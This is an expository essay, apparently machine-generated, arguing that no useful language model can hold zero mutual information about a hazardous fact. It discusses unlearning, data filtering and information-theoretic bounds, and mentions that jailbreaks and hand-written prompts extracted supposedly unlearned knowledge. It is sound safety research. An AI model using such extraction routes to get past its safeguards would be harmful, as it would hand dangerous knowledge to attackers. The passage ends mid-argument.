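# Why no useful AI model can be shown to hold zero information about a hazardous fact, and what can be claimed instead

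## Background: removing knowledge from a model and measuring information

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and most of what it can do depends on a long list of numbers called its weights (W). The weights come from training on a large amount of writing, some of which concerns weapons, disease and computer intrusion. Developers and outside auditors therefore want to show that a given model lacks a given piece of dangerous knowledge, and to do that they need a definition of lacking knowledge. One definition comes from information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how much information one thing carries about another. Under this definition, a model lacks the knowledge only if its weights carry no information about the dangerous fact.

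### What training leaves in the weights

During training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. After some trillions of words, the developer stops training and is left with the weights, which are far too small to be a copy of the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2024 model whose 8 billion weights take up about 32 gigabytes on disk and were trained on about 7 terabytes of text. Morris and colleagues also trained small models on random strings, where there is nothing to learn except the strings themselves, and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) At that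 rate, 8 billion weights could hold 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the text.

Morris and colleagues divide the information a trained model retains into memorization, which is information about the particular training data, and generalization, which is information about the process that produces such data. A model that has learned arithmetic can complete a sum it never saw. Other facts can't be inferred from anything else, so a model has to store them. Li (2026) calculates in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that if an institution could have opened in any of about 500 years, storing its founding year takes about 9 bits. That is two or three weights' worth of storage in a file of billions, and an ordinary weight file has no index showing where the fact is stored.

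### Why developers want some knowledge gone

The chief worry is that models could help people with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In 2025 several leading developers conceded that they could no longer exclude this. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects their statements: Anthropic "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would significantly assist people with basic scientific training in obtaining or producing such weapons, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and Google DeepMind expected that a revision of Gemini 2.5 Pro might soon reach the company's warning level.

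Much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning that both defenders and attackers can use it. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the examples of virology, which vaccine designers need, and software vulnerabilities, which people must understand in order to patch them. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests and run classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. Neither measure alters the knowledge stored in the model. Both also depend on the developer controlling access, and many models have no such control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, point out that anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, one whose weights its developer has published, and that no one can recall it afterwards. Safeguards outside the weights are therefore of little use when an open-weight model contains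 hazardous knowledge.

### Unlearning and data filtering

Two methods target the knowledge itself. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. Data filtering removes material on a subject from the training data before training.

Unlearning originated in privacy law. *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the European Union's data protection regulation and similar laws elsewhere gave people a right to demand the deletion of their data, but that deleting a record from a database does not change a model that has already learned from it. Retraining the model from scratch without the record would fix this, but it is expensive, so researchers looked for cheaper procedures whose result is exactly or approximately indistinguishable from the retrained model. For language models, these procedures are mostly short bouts of further training. Gradient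 ascent reverses the training rule on the unwanted text, which makes that text less probable. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) towards a random direction when the input concerns the unwanted subject, and holds them steady otherwise. Any such procedure has to preserve the benign facts (B), the harmless knowledge that a useful model must keep.

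To filter their training data, O'Brien and colleagues compiled a list of telltale terms from some 24,000 biology papers and documents, then checked every training document against it. More than nine in ten passed this check. Their stricter filter discarded every document with two or more of the terms. A milder version sent such documents from the last phase of training to a classifier, which let the harmless ones back in. They then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining data. The full filtering pipeline used less than one per cent of the computation that training took.

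Companies filter too, though they publish little about it. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in Fortune (2025), the company removed harmful content from the training data of an open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the safeguard of choice for models trained on biological sequences instead of prose. The developers of Evo 2, for example, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans.

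*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compares pairs of models trained with and without material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out this material lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Blind guessing scores 25%, so about two thirds of the model's margin over guessing remained. The score alone is not enough to tell whether that remainder came from documents the filter missed or from ordinary science.

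### Why absence needs a definition

If a developer does one of these things and then announces that the model does not know how to carry out some dangerous step, an auditor will want to know what observation would disprove this.

Asking a model about a fact is the natural way to test whether the fact has been removed, but this test can fail badly. *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) demonstrates this with models for which the right verdict is known in advance. Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of twelve. Some models learned the cities, while others never saw the facts about 48 of the people. A third group learned everything and then went through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, so that the birthplaces were still encoded there by construction. On questions about the 48, the frozen-layer models answered correctly about as rarely as the models that had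 never seen those facts. On a scale where 0.5 means that a test cannot tell the two groups apart and 1 means that it separates them perfectly, the models' answers scored between 0.51 and 0.58. The models were small and the facts artificial, but one clear case of a model that still encodes a fact it fails to give is enough to show that such failures don't prove the fact is absent.

Deeb and Roger (2024) explain in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that output tests measure a model's propensity to use knowledge, which an unlearning method may lower without removing the knowledge itself. Morris and colleagues note that a sufficiently contrived prompt can make a language model emit almost any string, so a model that gives the answer may have got it from the prompt rather than from its weights.

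Comparing the altered model with a retrained one works better, at least for privacy. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for this standard, which requires the altered model to be indistinguishable from one trained without a precisely specified set of documents. But hazardous knowledge seldom comes with such a set. In their example, someone has to decide whether a request to forget bomb-making covers only the assembly instructions or also a good deal of chemistry. Even when the set is clear, the comparison concerns the influence of those documents, whereas the auditor asked about a fact, which a model that never saw them might have learned elsewhere.

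### Measuring information

Information theory lets us state a claim about the contents of the weights without mentioning any particular test. *CS5275 Lecture 8* (Scarlett, 2025) concisely presents the few definitions needed.

The target (T) is the hazardous fact whose absence from the model is in question. The theory treats T as a random variable, which is a quantity with a list of possible values and a probability for each. The fact itself is settled, and the probabilities describe the uncertainty of someone who has not yet learned it. For example, Deeb and Roger use the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but someone who doesn't know that would assign a probability to each year.

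The entropy of a random variable is the average uncertainty in it, measured in bits:

H(X) = Σ P(x) log₂(1/P(x))

A choice between two equally likely dates has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among 16 equally likely options has 4 bits. If one of the two dates is 90% probable, the entropy drops to about 0.47 bits. Entropy does not measure importance, so one bit about a pathogen counts the same as one bit about a coin toss.

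Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty left in X once someone has seen Y:

H(X|Y) = Σ P(y) H(X|Y = y)

Suppose that the 16 options fall into four groups of four and that a clue names the right group. Four options remain, so the conditional entropy is 2 bits. The mutual information between X and Y is the difference that seeing Y has made:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here the mutual information is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. Mutual information is never negative, it is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent, meaning that seeing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. Seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X only on average, so a single observation can increase it. For example, if something is 99% certain, its entropy is only about 0.08 bits, but an observation that makes the odds even raises the entropy to 1 bit.

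For a model, I(T;W) is the average number of bits by which seeing the weights W reduces uncertainty about the target T. The weights also count as a random variable, partly because training involves chance and partly because a different fact might have led to different training text and therefore different weights. Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if I(T;W) is zero.

People seldom come to a model knowing nothing, so one more definition is necessary. Conditional mutual information measures what Y adds for someone who already has Z:

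I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Let Z be the clue that names the right group of four, and let Y be a second clue that halves whatever group is left. After Z, Y cuts the options from four to two, so it gives 1 bit. Repeating Z would give nothing. Prior knowledge can also make a clue more informative. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and writes down only whether they match. The note alone gives no information about the first coin, but it gives 1 bit about that coin to a reader who has seen the second. What a person knows without the model is called side information.

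### Two inequalities

The data-processing inequality states that computing on a source cannot raise its mutual information with anything else. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Z cannot contain information about X that Y lacks, because anyone who has Y could run the computation and produce Z. Formally, the uncertainty about X given Z alone is at least the uncertainty given both Y and Z, which equals the uncertainty given Y alone because Z adds nothing once Y is known. The computation may involve random choices, as long as they have no separate connection to X. Similarly, enhancing a photograph of a page cannot reveal words the camera failed to capture, unless the person enhancing it supplies them from elsewhere. The same limit applies to a model's weights, so any answer, measurement or altered copy derived from them without outside help contains no more information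 about X than the weights do.

Fano's inequality connects information with successful guessing. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a version for a question with two equally likely answers. If a guess is wrong with probability e, then its mutual information with the true answer is at least

1 − H₂(e)

where H₂(e) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities e and 1 − e. To see why, imagine someone who has the guess and wants the truth. All they still need to learn is whether the guess is right, and that question has an entropy of H₂(e). Whatever remains of the original bit, the guess must already have supplied.

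| How often the guess is right | Least information in the guess |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |

By the data-processing inequality, a guess made from the weights alone can't contain more information about the target than the weights do. So if someone can guess the target correctly 90% of the time using only the weights, I(T;W) is at least 0.53 bits.

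The error rate is an average over the possible answers, so one question isn't enough to estimate it. A program that always prints "1948" gives the right founding year for the World Health Organization but carries no information about it, since it would have printed the same had the answer been 1949. An experimenter needs many questions of one kind, and sets of randomly generated facts such as Kaleem's birthplaces work well. The inequality also runs in only one direction. It proves Deeb and Roger's statement that high accuracy means that mutual information has to be high, but not their statement that accuracy close to chance means that it is "probably low". That second statement is a judgement about how good the guesser was, because a poor guesser can fail even with all the information available.

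### The adversary

Computer security researchers usually make the guesser explicit and call them the adversary. Here the adversary is anyone who tries to obtain the target from the weights. They may have the full weights, because the developer published them or someone stole them. They can then ask the model questions, read its internal activations, delete parts of the network, fine-tune it (continue its training on a small collection of texts) or run any other program on the file.

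What an adversary can achieve depends on how much work it can do. An unbounded adversary has unlimited computation and can carry out any procedure, however long it takes. A bounded adversary has a limited budget of computation, data, queries to the model and time. For example, a thief who tries one combination every second is very unlikely to open a six-digit lock in a minute, but is certain to open it within a fortnight. Mutual information corresponds to the unbounded adversary because its formula contains probabilities but no term for effort. Experimenters are always bounded adversaries, and some now report their budget along with the result. The study of protein models, for example, measures the computation needed to restore a capability that filtering had kept out.

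## Absence defined as zero mutual information

Developers use the word "unlearning" both for removing knowledge from a model and for making that knowledge harder to get out. In 2024 Deeb and Roger proposed a definition for language models under which only removal counts. Here the target T is the answer to some question, and W stands for the weights after the unlearning procedure has run. The procedure has fully removed the information if and only if

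I(T;W) = 0

Deeb and Roger explain the formula with a counterfactual in which the World Health Organization was founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the training text gave that year, and the developer trained a model on this text and ran the same unlearning procedure. If the procedure works, the resulting weights should not differ predictably from the actual ones. Chance will still make them differ, but the definition forbids only differences that depend on the answer.

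Zero mutual information requires every possible set of weights to be exactly as likely under one answer as under the other, so even a slight imbalance breaks this condition. Suppose one weight is positive in 60% of runs when the answer is 1948 and in 40% of runs when it is 1949, and nothing else in the file depends on the answer. If the two years were equally likely beforehand, someone who guesses the year from that weight will be right 60% of the time. The mutual information is about 0.03 bits, so the procedure fails to meet the condition.

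Mutual information doesn't depend on whether the model's answers are right. A model that always gave the wrong one of the two years would score zero on a test but still carry a full bit of information, since anyone who noticed the pattern could swap the answers. A commenter on Roger's *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* raises this worry about a model in which every fact about Harry Potter has turned into its opposite.

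### Questions that nobody could guess

Anyone who knows what the World Health Organization is and has a rough sense of history can rule out that it is a million years old. A model with that much general knowledge therefore has some information about the organization's founding date, no matter what the developer does to remove the date itself. For this reason, Deeb and Roger apply their definition only to questions that are "practically impossible to guess", such as the choice between two neighbouring years.

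Even the choice between 1948 and 1949 is impossible to guess only for someone who lacks related facts. Anyone who has read a news report about the organization's fiftieth anniversary in 1998 can work out the year by subtraction. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes this as a common failure, in which a model no longer recalls a fact directly but can often still recover it by reasoning through several related ones. It proposes mapping the chains of reasoning that lead to the fact, then unlearning enough of the supporting knowledge to cut them all. Whether an answer is impossible to guess therefore depends on everything else the model retains, and a developer can't determine that from the question alone.

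Deeb and Roger faced this problem when they chose facts for their experiments. They wanted sets in which someone who knew all the facts but one, plus the rest of the training data, still could not realistically guess the remaining fact. They had to filter WMDP, a published collection of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, because some of its questions tested skills and others drew on the same piece of information. They were confident of independence only for birthdays they had generated at random for invented people. They also say their evaluation does not extend to capabilities such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

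The definition fits a birthday or a catalogue number well, but it fits a laboratory procedure much less well, since a chemist could work out part of the procedure. In his post, Roger is more hopeful about how widely the definition applies. He expects some bodies of knowledge, virology above all, to be very hard to rediscover from scratch, and he points out that many skills depend on facts that a developer could remove. For example, nobody can write Python without knowing its syntax. But he also says that removal cannot prevent a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose, as when the skills that help a student with a security exercise also help a criminal. He adds that a model can rediscover the missing information or pick it up from a document in the prompt, and he expects this problem to grow as models become more capable.

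The word "practically" is also odd, because it makes the definition's scope depend on effort, which mutual information ignores. What a person can practically guess depends on how clever they are and how long they try.

### Protection against every attack

For a question that qualifies, zero mutual information gives an assurance that testing cannot. By the data-processing inequality, an adversary who works from the weights alone can then learn nothing about the target. This holds for prompts, readings of the internal activations, and techniques not yet invented, so an auditor would not need a list of attacks.

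Testing a model against a list of attacks has been an unreliable way to show that it lacks knowledge. Deeb and Roger observe that no one can try every jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training), so when some fail, others might still work. Models treated with the unlearning method RMU held up well against many automated attacks before other researchers broke them with prompts written by hand. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, also found little of the knowledge that jailbreaks could still extract from RMU models.

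A definition based only on a model's output would miss information that remains in its internal representations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats a model as two parts, a backbone that computes these representations and a decoder that turns them into words. An unlearning method can make the decoder insensitive to the hazardous answer, so that the output carries almost no information about it. The information in the representations depends only on the backbone, and it stays above a positive minimum however the decoder changes. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) therefore measures mutual information between the target and the representations, and calls the part shared by the models before and after unlearning "residual knowledge". If the weights held zero information about the answer and the input didn't give it away, the representations and output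 would hold none either, because the model computes both from the weights and the input. The weights can still hold information when a representation or an output holds none.

Deeb and Roger accept that their standard is stronger than safety requires, since making the information hard enough to reach might suffice. They prefer removal because developers struggle to judge how hard a jailbreak is and have tended to overestimate the difficulty.

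### Shannon's perfect secrecy

The definition has a precedent in cryptography. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon considered an enemy who intercepts an enciphered message (a cryptogram), knows how the cipher works but not the key, and has unlimited time and manpower. He called secrecy perfect if the interception doesn't change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible message. He proved that this happens exactly when the probability of each cryptogram is the same whatever the message. Deeb and Roger's counterfactual is the same condition, with weights in place of the cryptogram and the target in place of the message.

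Shannon's smallest example has two messages, yes and no. Under one key, "yes" becomes 0 and "no" becomes 1, and under the other key it is the reverse. If the sender picks the key by tossing a fair coin, an enemy who intercepts a 0 learns nothing about which message was sent, however much computation they use. Perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so Shannon thought it suitable mainly for correspondence at the highest levels of command, or for cases with very few possible messages.

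In the same example, the cryptogram carries a full bit of information for someone who has the key. Likewise, I(T;W) = 0 protects only against an adversary who has no relevant information of their own. If the adversary has side information Z, the developer would also need I(T;W|Z) = 0.

A model's weights must also be useful to the same people who must not learn the target from them. A cipher has no such requirement, since it works just as well when its cryptograms look like noise to everyone without the key.

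### What has to be settled first

The argument so far has treated T and W as random variables, but the year the World Health Organization was founded, 1948, is fixed, and so are the numbers in a downloaded weight file. Mutual information is not defined for a single model and a single fact by themselves. Morris and colleagues call such objects singletons and say that nobody can measure an entropy from a single sample. The usual remedy, which *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) adopts, is to treat the weights as one outcome of a random training process. Shannon did something similar for ciphers. A sender uses only one key, but the enemy doesn't know which, so the keys that "might have been" used matter just as much.

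I(T;W) = 0 describes a procedure across all its possible runs, so an auditor cannot verify it by inspecting a single weight file. A direct check would mean training many models on text that gives one answer and many on text that gives the other, applying unlearning to all of them, and looking for a difference between the two groups. This is possible for small models and invented facts. For a large model it would be prohibitively expensive, and failing to find a difference would still not prove that there was none.

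Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. They measure the information a model holds about a text by how much shorter that program can be when it has access to the weights. This measure makes sense for a single model and a single text. However, the shortest length can vary between programming languages by up to a constant, which can easily exceed the bit or two of information in question for a founding year. No one can compute the measure exactly either, so Morris and colleagues estimate it from the probability the model gives to the text. That estimate is unreliable for unlearned models, because a method such as gradient ascent lowers the probability whether or not the fact is still in the weights.

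To use mutual information, someone must therefore choose a probability for each possible answer. The definition becomes trivial if a developer who knows the answer assigns it a probability of 1, because there is then no uncertainty for the weights to reduce and every model passes. If every answer has at least some probability, the exact figures don't affect whether the mutual information is zero, because that only requires the weights to be equally likely under every answer. The figures do affect its size when it isn't zero. The weight that comes out positive in 60% or 40% of runs, depending on the year, carries about 0.03 bits if the two years are equally likely, but only about 0.001 bits if one of them is 99% probable. An auditor can therefore conclude very little from a small reported leakage without knowing the probabilities used to calculate it.

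Mutual information also depends on whose probabilities are used. Shannon used the enemy's, which describe what the enemy knew beforehand. He admitted that they could be hard to determine, and thought that for a message between Martian invaders they would be too uncertain to mean anything. For hazardous knowledge, these probabilities differ from one adversary to another. A novice might consider every year of the twentieth century equally likely for the founding of the World Health Organization, an uncertainty of 6.6 bits. If the model tells the novice that the United Nations set up the organization and itself dates from 1945, 56 years remain and the uncertainty falls to 5.8 bits. A historian who already knew this gains no information from the same weights.

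The definition also needs a rule for how the training text would have changed if the answer had been different. Deeb and Roger make the weights depend on the answer but don't specify how, and the choice of rule can determine whether the mutual information is zero. Suppose the only relevant texts are a sentence that gives the founding year as 1948 and a report of the fiftieth anniversary in 1998, and the developer filters out the sentence. If a different answer would have changed only that sentence, the remaining text is the same in both cases and the mutual information is zero. If the anniversary would also have moved to 1999 had the answer been 1949, the weights may still carry the full bit. The second rule is more realistic, but it is hard to apply to science. If some reaction ran at a different temperature, much of chemistry would presumably be different too, and nobody has a principled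 way to write the textbooks of that world. The rule is simple for a randomly generated birthday, because only the date would change.

### Deleting a record and removing a fact

Much of the research on unlearning uses definitions that sound similar but concern particular training documents. The strictest compare the altered model with one retrained without those documents. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the standard version. For any set R of possible weights, it requires

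P(retrained weights in R) ≤ e^ε × P(altered weights in R) + δ

and the same with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce every set of weights with the same probability. When a proof guarantees small values of ε and δ, researchers speak of certified removal. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) considers such certificates impractical for large language models. But even a perfect certificate would answer a different question from the auditor's.

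Suppose ten training documents give the founding year of the World Health Organization, and the author of one asks the developer to delete it. The developer retrains the model from scratch without that document. The deletion is perfect, with ε and δ at zero, but the model still answers 1948 because it learned the year from the other nine. Triantafillou and colleagues call this kind of deletion "untraining" and stress that it removes only the knowledge that the deleted examples added.

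Conversely, suppose the developer keeps all ten documents but blanks out the year, and nothing else in the training data bears on it. The weights then carry no information about the year, but a membership inference test, which guesses whether a given document was in the training data, might well detect all ten. Deeb and Roger reject such tests as a measure of whether dangerous knowledge is gone, as do Triantafillou and colleagues.

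Several definitions based on mutual information still concern training records. In *LoTUS*, Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues (2025) divide what an image classifier has captured from a set of pictures into global information, which other pictures share, and information specific to that set. For cats, body shape is global and an unusual fur pattern is specific. Their method is designed to remove the specific part and keep the rest. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*, Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) apply this reasoning to a single picture. If one picture of a black cat is withdrawn from a million, an unlearning procedure should change almost nothing in the model.

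*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) proposes *marginal unlearning*, in which an observer sees a model's output and tries to tell whether the input came from the retained data or from a mixture of the retained and withdrawn data. The model passes if the output barely shifts the odds between these two sources, and in the exact case the mutual information between output and source is zero. One advantage is that an auditor can check this without a retrained model for comparison, and *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) applies the idea to language models. But the zero mutual information concerns only the source of the input. If the withdrawn documents resemble the retained ones closely enough, the model passes unchanged and keeps every fact it learned from them.

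Triantafillou and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for the more ambitious goal of matching a model that never trained on any example of the unwanted concept. In the founding-year example, this would mean removing all ten documents instead of one. This goal requires a well-defined set of examples to leave out, and they accept that some general capabilities have no such set. The standard is still a retrained model, so the unlearned model may keep whatever the retrained one could infer from the remaining data.

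Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) defend this allowance in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*. They wanted to ensure that no function of an image classifier's weights could reveal anything about a withdrawn set of pictures, an aim very close to Deeb and Roger's. But if all the pictures show faces, anyone can infer that the withdrawn ones probably show two eyes each, even without the model. Golatkar and colleagues therefore count only the information that the retained pictures do not already supply. Deeb and Roger's formula has no such allowance, so anything the weights reveal about the target counts against the model, even if all of it came from harmless text that the developer meant to keep.

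## The argument that a useful model cannot meet the definition

Because the formula counts everything the weights reveal about the target, harmless text can break the condition as easily as hazardous text. For many scientific targets it always does, provided the model remains useful. The argument has three premises:

1. The target T is absent from a model only if I(T;W) = 0.
2. A useful model lets anyone who holds its weights recover the benign facts B.
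3. B is not statistically independent of T, so I(T;B) > 0.

Premise 1 is Deeb and Roger's definition. Premise 2 spells out what "useful" means. A chemistry tutor, for example, is useful only if it can supply ordinary chemistry. Premise 3 is a claim about how facts are connected, and it needs the most defence.

### The proof

Premise 2 means that some procedure g, such as asking the model a fixed list of questions, recovers the benign facts B from the weights W, so that g(W) = B. Xie, in *Data-processing, Fano*, notes that recovery without error is possible exactly when H(B|W) = 0, meaning that the weights leave no uncertainty about B. The procedure must get the facts from the weights whatever those facts happen to be, so a program that always prints the same list does not count.

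Anyone who has the weights can compute B, so being handed B as well would not help them:

H(T|W) = H(T|W,B)

Someone who has both the weights and B is, on average, no more uncertain about the target than someone who has only B:

H(T|W,B) ≤ H(T|B)

Subtracting these uncertainties from H(T) turns them into mutual information and reverses the inequality:

I(T;W) = H(T) − H(T|W) ≥ H(T) − H(T|B) = I(T;B)

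The right-hand side is above zero by premise 3, so the weights carry information about the target. The target is therefore not absent, by premise 1.

This is the data-processing inequality, which Tulsiani (2025) proves by the same steps in *Information and Coding Theory*. Researchers often use it as a guarantee. For example, *Forgetting-MarI* uses it to show that if a model's output carries little information about which data an input came from, nothing computed from that output can carry more. Here the inequality is an obstacle for the developer, because the useful answers are computed from the weights, so any information about the target in those answers must be in the weights too.

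Suppose a process works under exactly one of 16 combinations of four solvents and four temperatures, and someone without the model considers all 16 equally likely. Their uncertainty is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Ordinary solubility tables show that three of the solvents cannot dissolve the ingredients, which leaves four combinations, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty. The tables therefore carry 4 − 2 = 2 bits about the target. Any model from which a reader can recover the tables leaks at least those 2 bits, even if its training data contained no text about the process. The reader's chance of guessing the combination on the first try rises from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4.

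### Benign facts recovered with errors

Real models make mistakes, so g(W) will usually be only an approximation of B. Zamani, Oechtering and Skoglund (2022), in *Bounds for Privacy-Utility Trade-off with Non-zero Leakage*, study someone who wants to publish useful data that is correlated with private data. They prove that the information published about the useful data can't exceed the leakage by more than the uncertainty that would remain about the useful data once the private data was known. With the target as the private data, the benign facts as the useful data and the weights as the publication, this becomes

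I(B;W) ≤ H(B|T) + I(T;W)

and rearranging gives

I(T;W) ≥ I(T;B) − H(B|W)

The last term, H(B|W), is the uncertainty about the benign facts that remains after reading the weights. To see why the inequality holds, suppose a reader of the weights is also given the rest of B, which takes H(B|W) bits on average. They now have all of B, and so at least I(T;B) bits about the target. The added information supplied at most H(B|W) of those bits, so the rest must have come from the weights. For each bit that the benign facts carry about the target, the model must therefore either leak that bit or lose a bit of the benign facts.

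In the solvent example, suppose the model's holder identifies the right solvent 90% of the time. The general form of Fano's inequality, which Tulsiani also proves, limits the remaining uncertainty about a choice among n options to

H₂(e) + e × log₂(n − 1)

where e is the error rate. With e = 0.1 and n = 4, this is 0.47 + 0.16 = 0.63 bits, so the weights still leak at least 1.37 of the 2 bits. The guaranteed leakage falls to zero only when the error rate reaches 75%, which is what blind guessing among four solvents would give.

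This inequality is less useful when the benign fact is only weakly connected to the target. Suppose the target is a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely, and the benign fact is the answer to another yes-or-no question that matches the target's answer 60% of the time. The benign fact then carries 1 − H₂(0.6) = 0.03 bits about the target. If the model gets the benign fact wrong 10% of the time, it may be missing up to 0.47 bits about that fact. The inequality then guarantees only that the leakage is at least 0.03 − 0.47 = −0.44 bits, which is uninformative because leakage is never negative.

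*Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) contains a stronger result for pairs of yes-or-no questions. If the weights depend on the target only through the benign fact, and the two are correlated at all, then the weights can hold zero information about the target only if they also hold none about the benign fact. Random mistakes therefore reduce the leak but don't eliminate it. If the benign fact agrees with the target 60% of the time, a model that is right about the benign fact 90% of the time gives an answer that agrees with the target 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), which leaks about 0.02 bits.

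A developer who knows the target can stop the leak by choosing which harmless answers the model gets wrong. Whenever the correct harmless answer agrees with the target, the developer falsifies it with probability one sixth. Agreement drops from 60% to 50%, so the model's answer carries no information about the target. But the model is now wrong about a tenth of such facts, so it does not satisfy premise 2. The method also fails against a reader who has a textbook, because only answers that agreed with the target were falsified. A reader who catches one of these errors learns the target with certainty.

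### Why scientific facts bear on one another

Premise 3 can be tested with the kind of counterfactual Deeb and Roger use to explain their definition. The test is whether the benign facts could all have stayed the same if the answer to the hazardous question had been different. The World Health Organization could have been founded in 1949 if the governments involved had taken a few months longer, and every boiling point and law of physics would have been the same. A model could therefore retain all of chemistry without holding any information about the founding date.

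Philosophers of science similarly distinguish accidental truths from laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares the true statement that all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter with the true statement that all uranium spheres are. Nobody has ever collected enough gold to make a mile-wide sphere, but someone could have done so without changing anything in physics. Uranium's critical mass, the amount above which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, rules out a uranium sphere that large. Such a sphere could exist only if uranium atoms behaved differently, which would also change everything that depends on their behavior.

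*Effect of Extreme Variations of Fundamental Constants* (Dergachev, Tran Tan and colleagues, 2024) calculates how electrons in atoms and small molecules would behave if the speed of light were lower. At a tenth of the real value, only the elements from hydrogen to sulfur are stable. At about a fourteenth, neon is no longer inert and is expected to take over the role of carbon, while the angle between the two bonds in a water molecule narrows from 104.5° to 90°. At about an eighteenth, the water molecule becomes straight and loses the uneven charge that makes water such a good solvent. At about a twentieth, ammonia changes from a pyramid to a flat molecule. Someone who wanted to change only the shape of water could not do it by changing the speed of light, because neon, ammonia and the periodic table would change too.

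The constants also have to change a lot to alter a single chemical fact modestly. King, Siddiqi and colleagues (2010), in *Chemistry as a function of the fine-structure constant*, found that multiplying the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetic forces, by seven would weaken the bond between oxygen and hydrogen in water by 7 kilocalories per mole. It would also weaken covalent bonds between other light atoms and reduce water's ability to form hydrogen bonds. Increasing the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's a hundredfold would strengthen the same oxygen-hydrogen bond by 11 kilocalories per mole. It would also strengthen the bonds in hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide.

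These calculations show that chemical facts are tied together, but not how much one fact reveals about another. Nobody working out a reaction temperature seriously considers that light might be fourteen times slower. The probabilities in I(T;B) describe the uncertainty of someone who does not yet know the facts and who learns about one substance by looking at others. A student can better guess whether an unfamiliar salt dissolves in water after seeing a table of similar salts. The table helps because the same laws govern all of them. For the unfamiliar salt to behave differently while its relatives did not, the laws would have to be different, a measurement in the table would have to be wrong, or the salt would have to differ from its relatives in a way that other measurements would reveal.

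Biology depends more on historical accident than chemistry does. A particular gene could have had a different sequence under the same laws of nature. But related species inherit many of the same accidents, so a gene in one species is evidence about the corresponding gene in another. The function of the resulting protein again depends on chemistry, and someone who has studied similar proteins can often make a good guess about it.

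Some facts about a hazardous process, such as the code name a laboratory gave it, are like founding dates, so premise 3 has to be judged separately for each target. The premise is a weak requirement, though, because it fails only if the benign facts taken together leave every possible answer exactly as probable as before, whatever those facts turn out to be. There is good reason to expect this for a founding date, because nothing connects a diplomatic timetable to solubility. But a reaction temperature is connected to such facts, and the only doubt is how strongly, which experiments on harmless training data can help measure.

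Checking the benign facts one at a time is not enough to show independence. Two harmless facts can each carry zero bits about the target but together determine it completely, as with the two coins and the note of whether they match.

### Many weak hints

Textbooks contain many facts, and facts that are almost useless individually can be decisive together. Suppose again that the target is a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, and that the model retains 100 harmless facts, each of which points to the right answer 60% of the time. Whichever answer is right, the facts point to the wrong one independently of one another.

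Each hint carries only 0.03 bits, and a guess based on one hint is wrong 40% of the time. But someone who recovers all 100 and goes with the majority, tossing a coin to break a tie, will be right about 98% of the time, because on average 60 of the hints point the right way and the number rarely drops below 50. Even 25 hints are enough to be right about 85% of the time. By Fano's inequality, a guess that is right 98% of the time must contain at least 0.85 bits, so the weights leak most of the single bit there was to learn.

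Multiplying 0.03 by 100 would give about 3 bits, which is impossible when the target has an entropy of only 1. The hints overlap, and each new one adds less for someone who has already seen the others. The chain rule for mutual information takes this into account by adding up what each hint contributes given the earlier ones:

I(T;B₁,…,B₁₀₀) = I(T;B₁) + I(T;B₂|B₁) + … + I(T;B₁₀₀|B₁,…,B₉₉)

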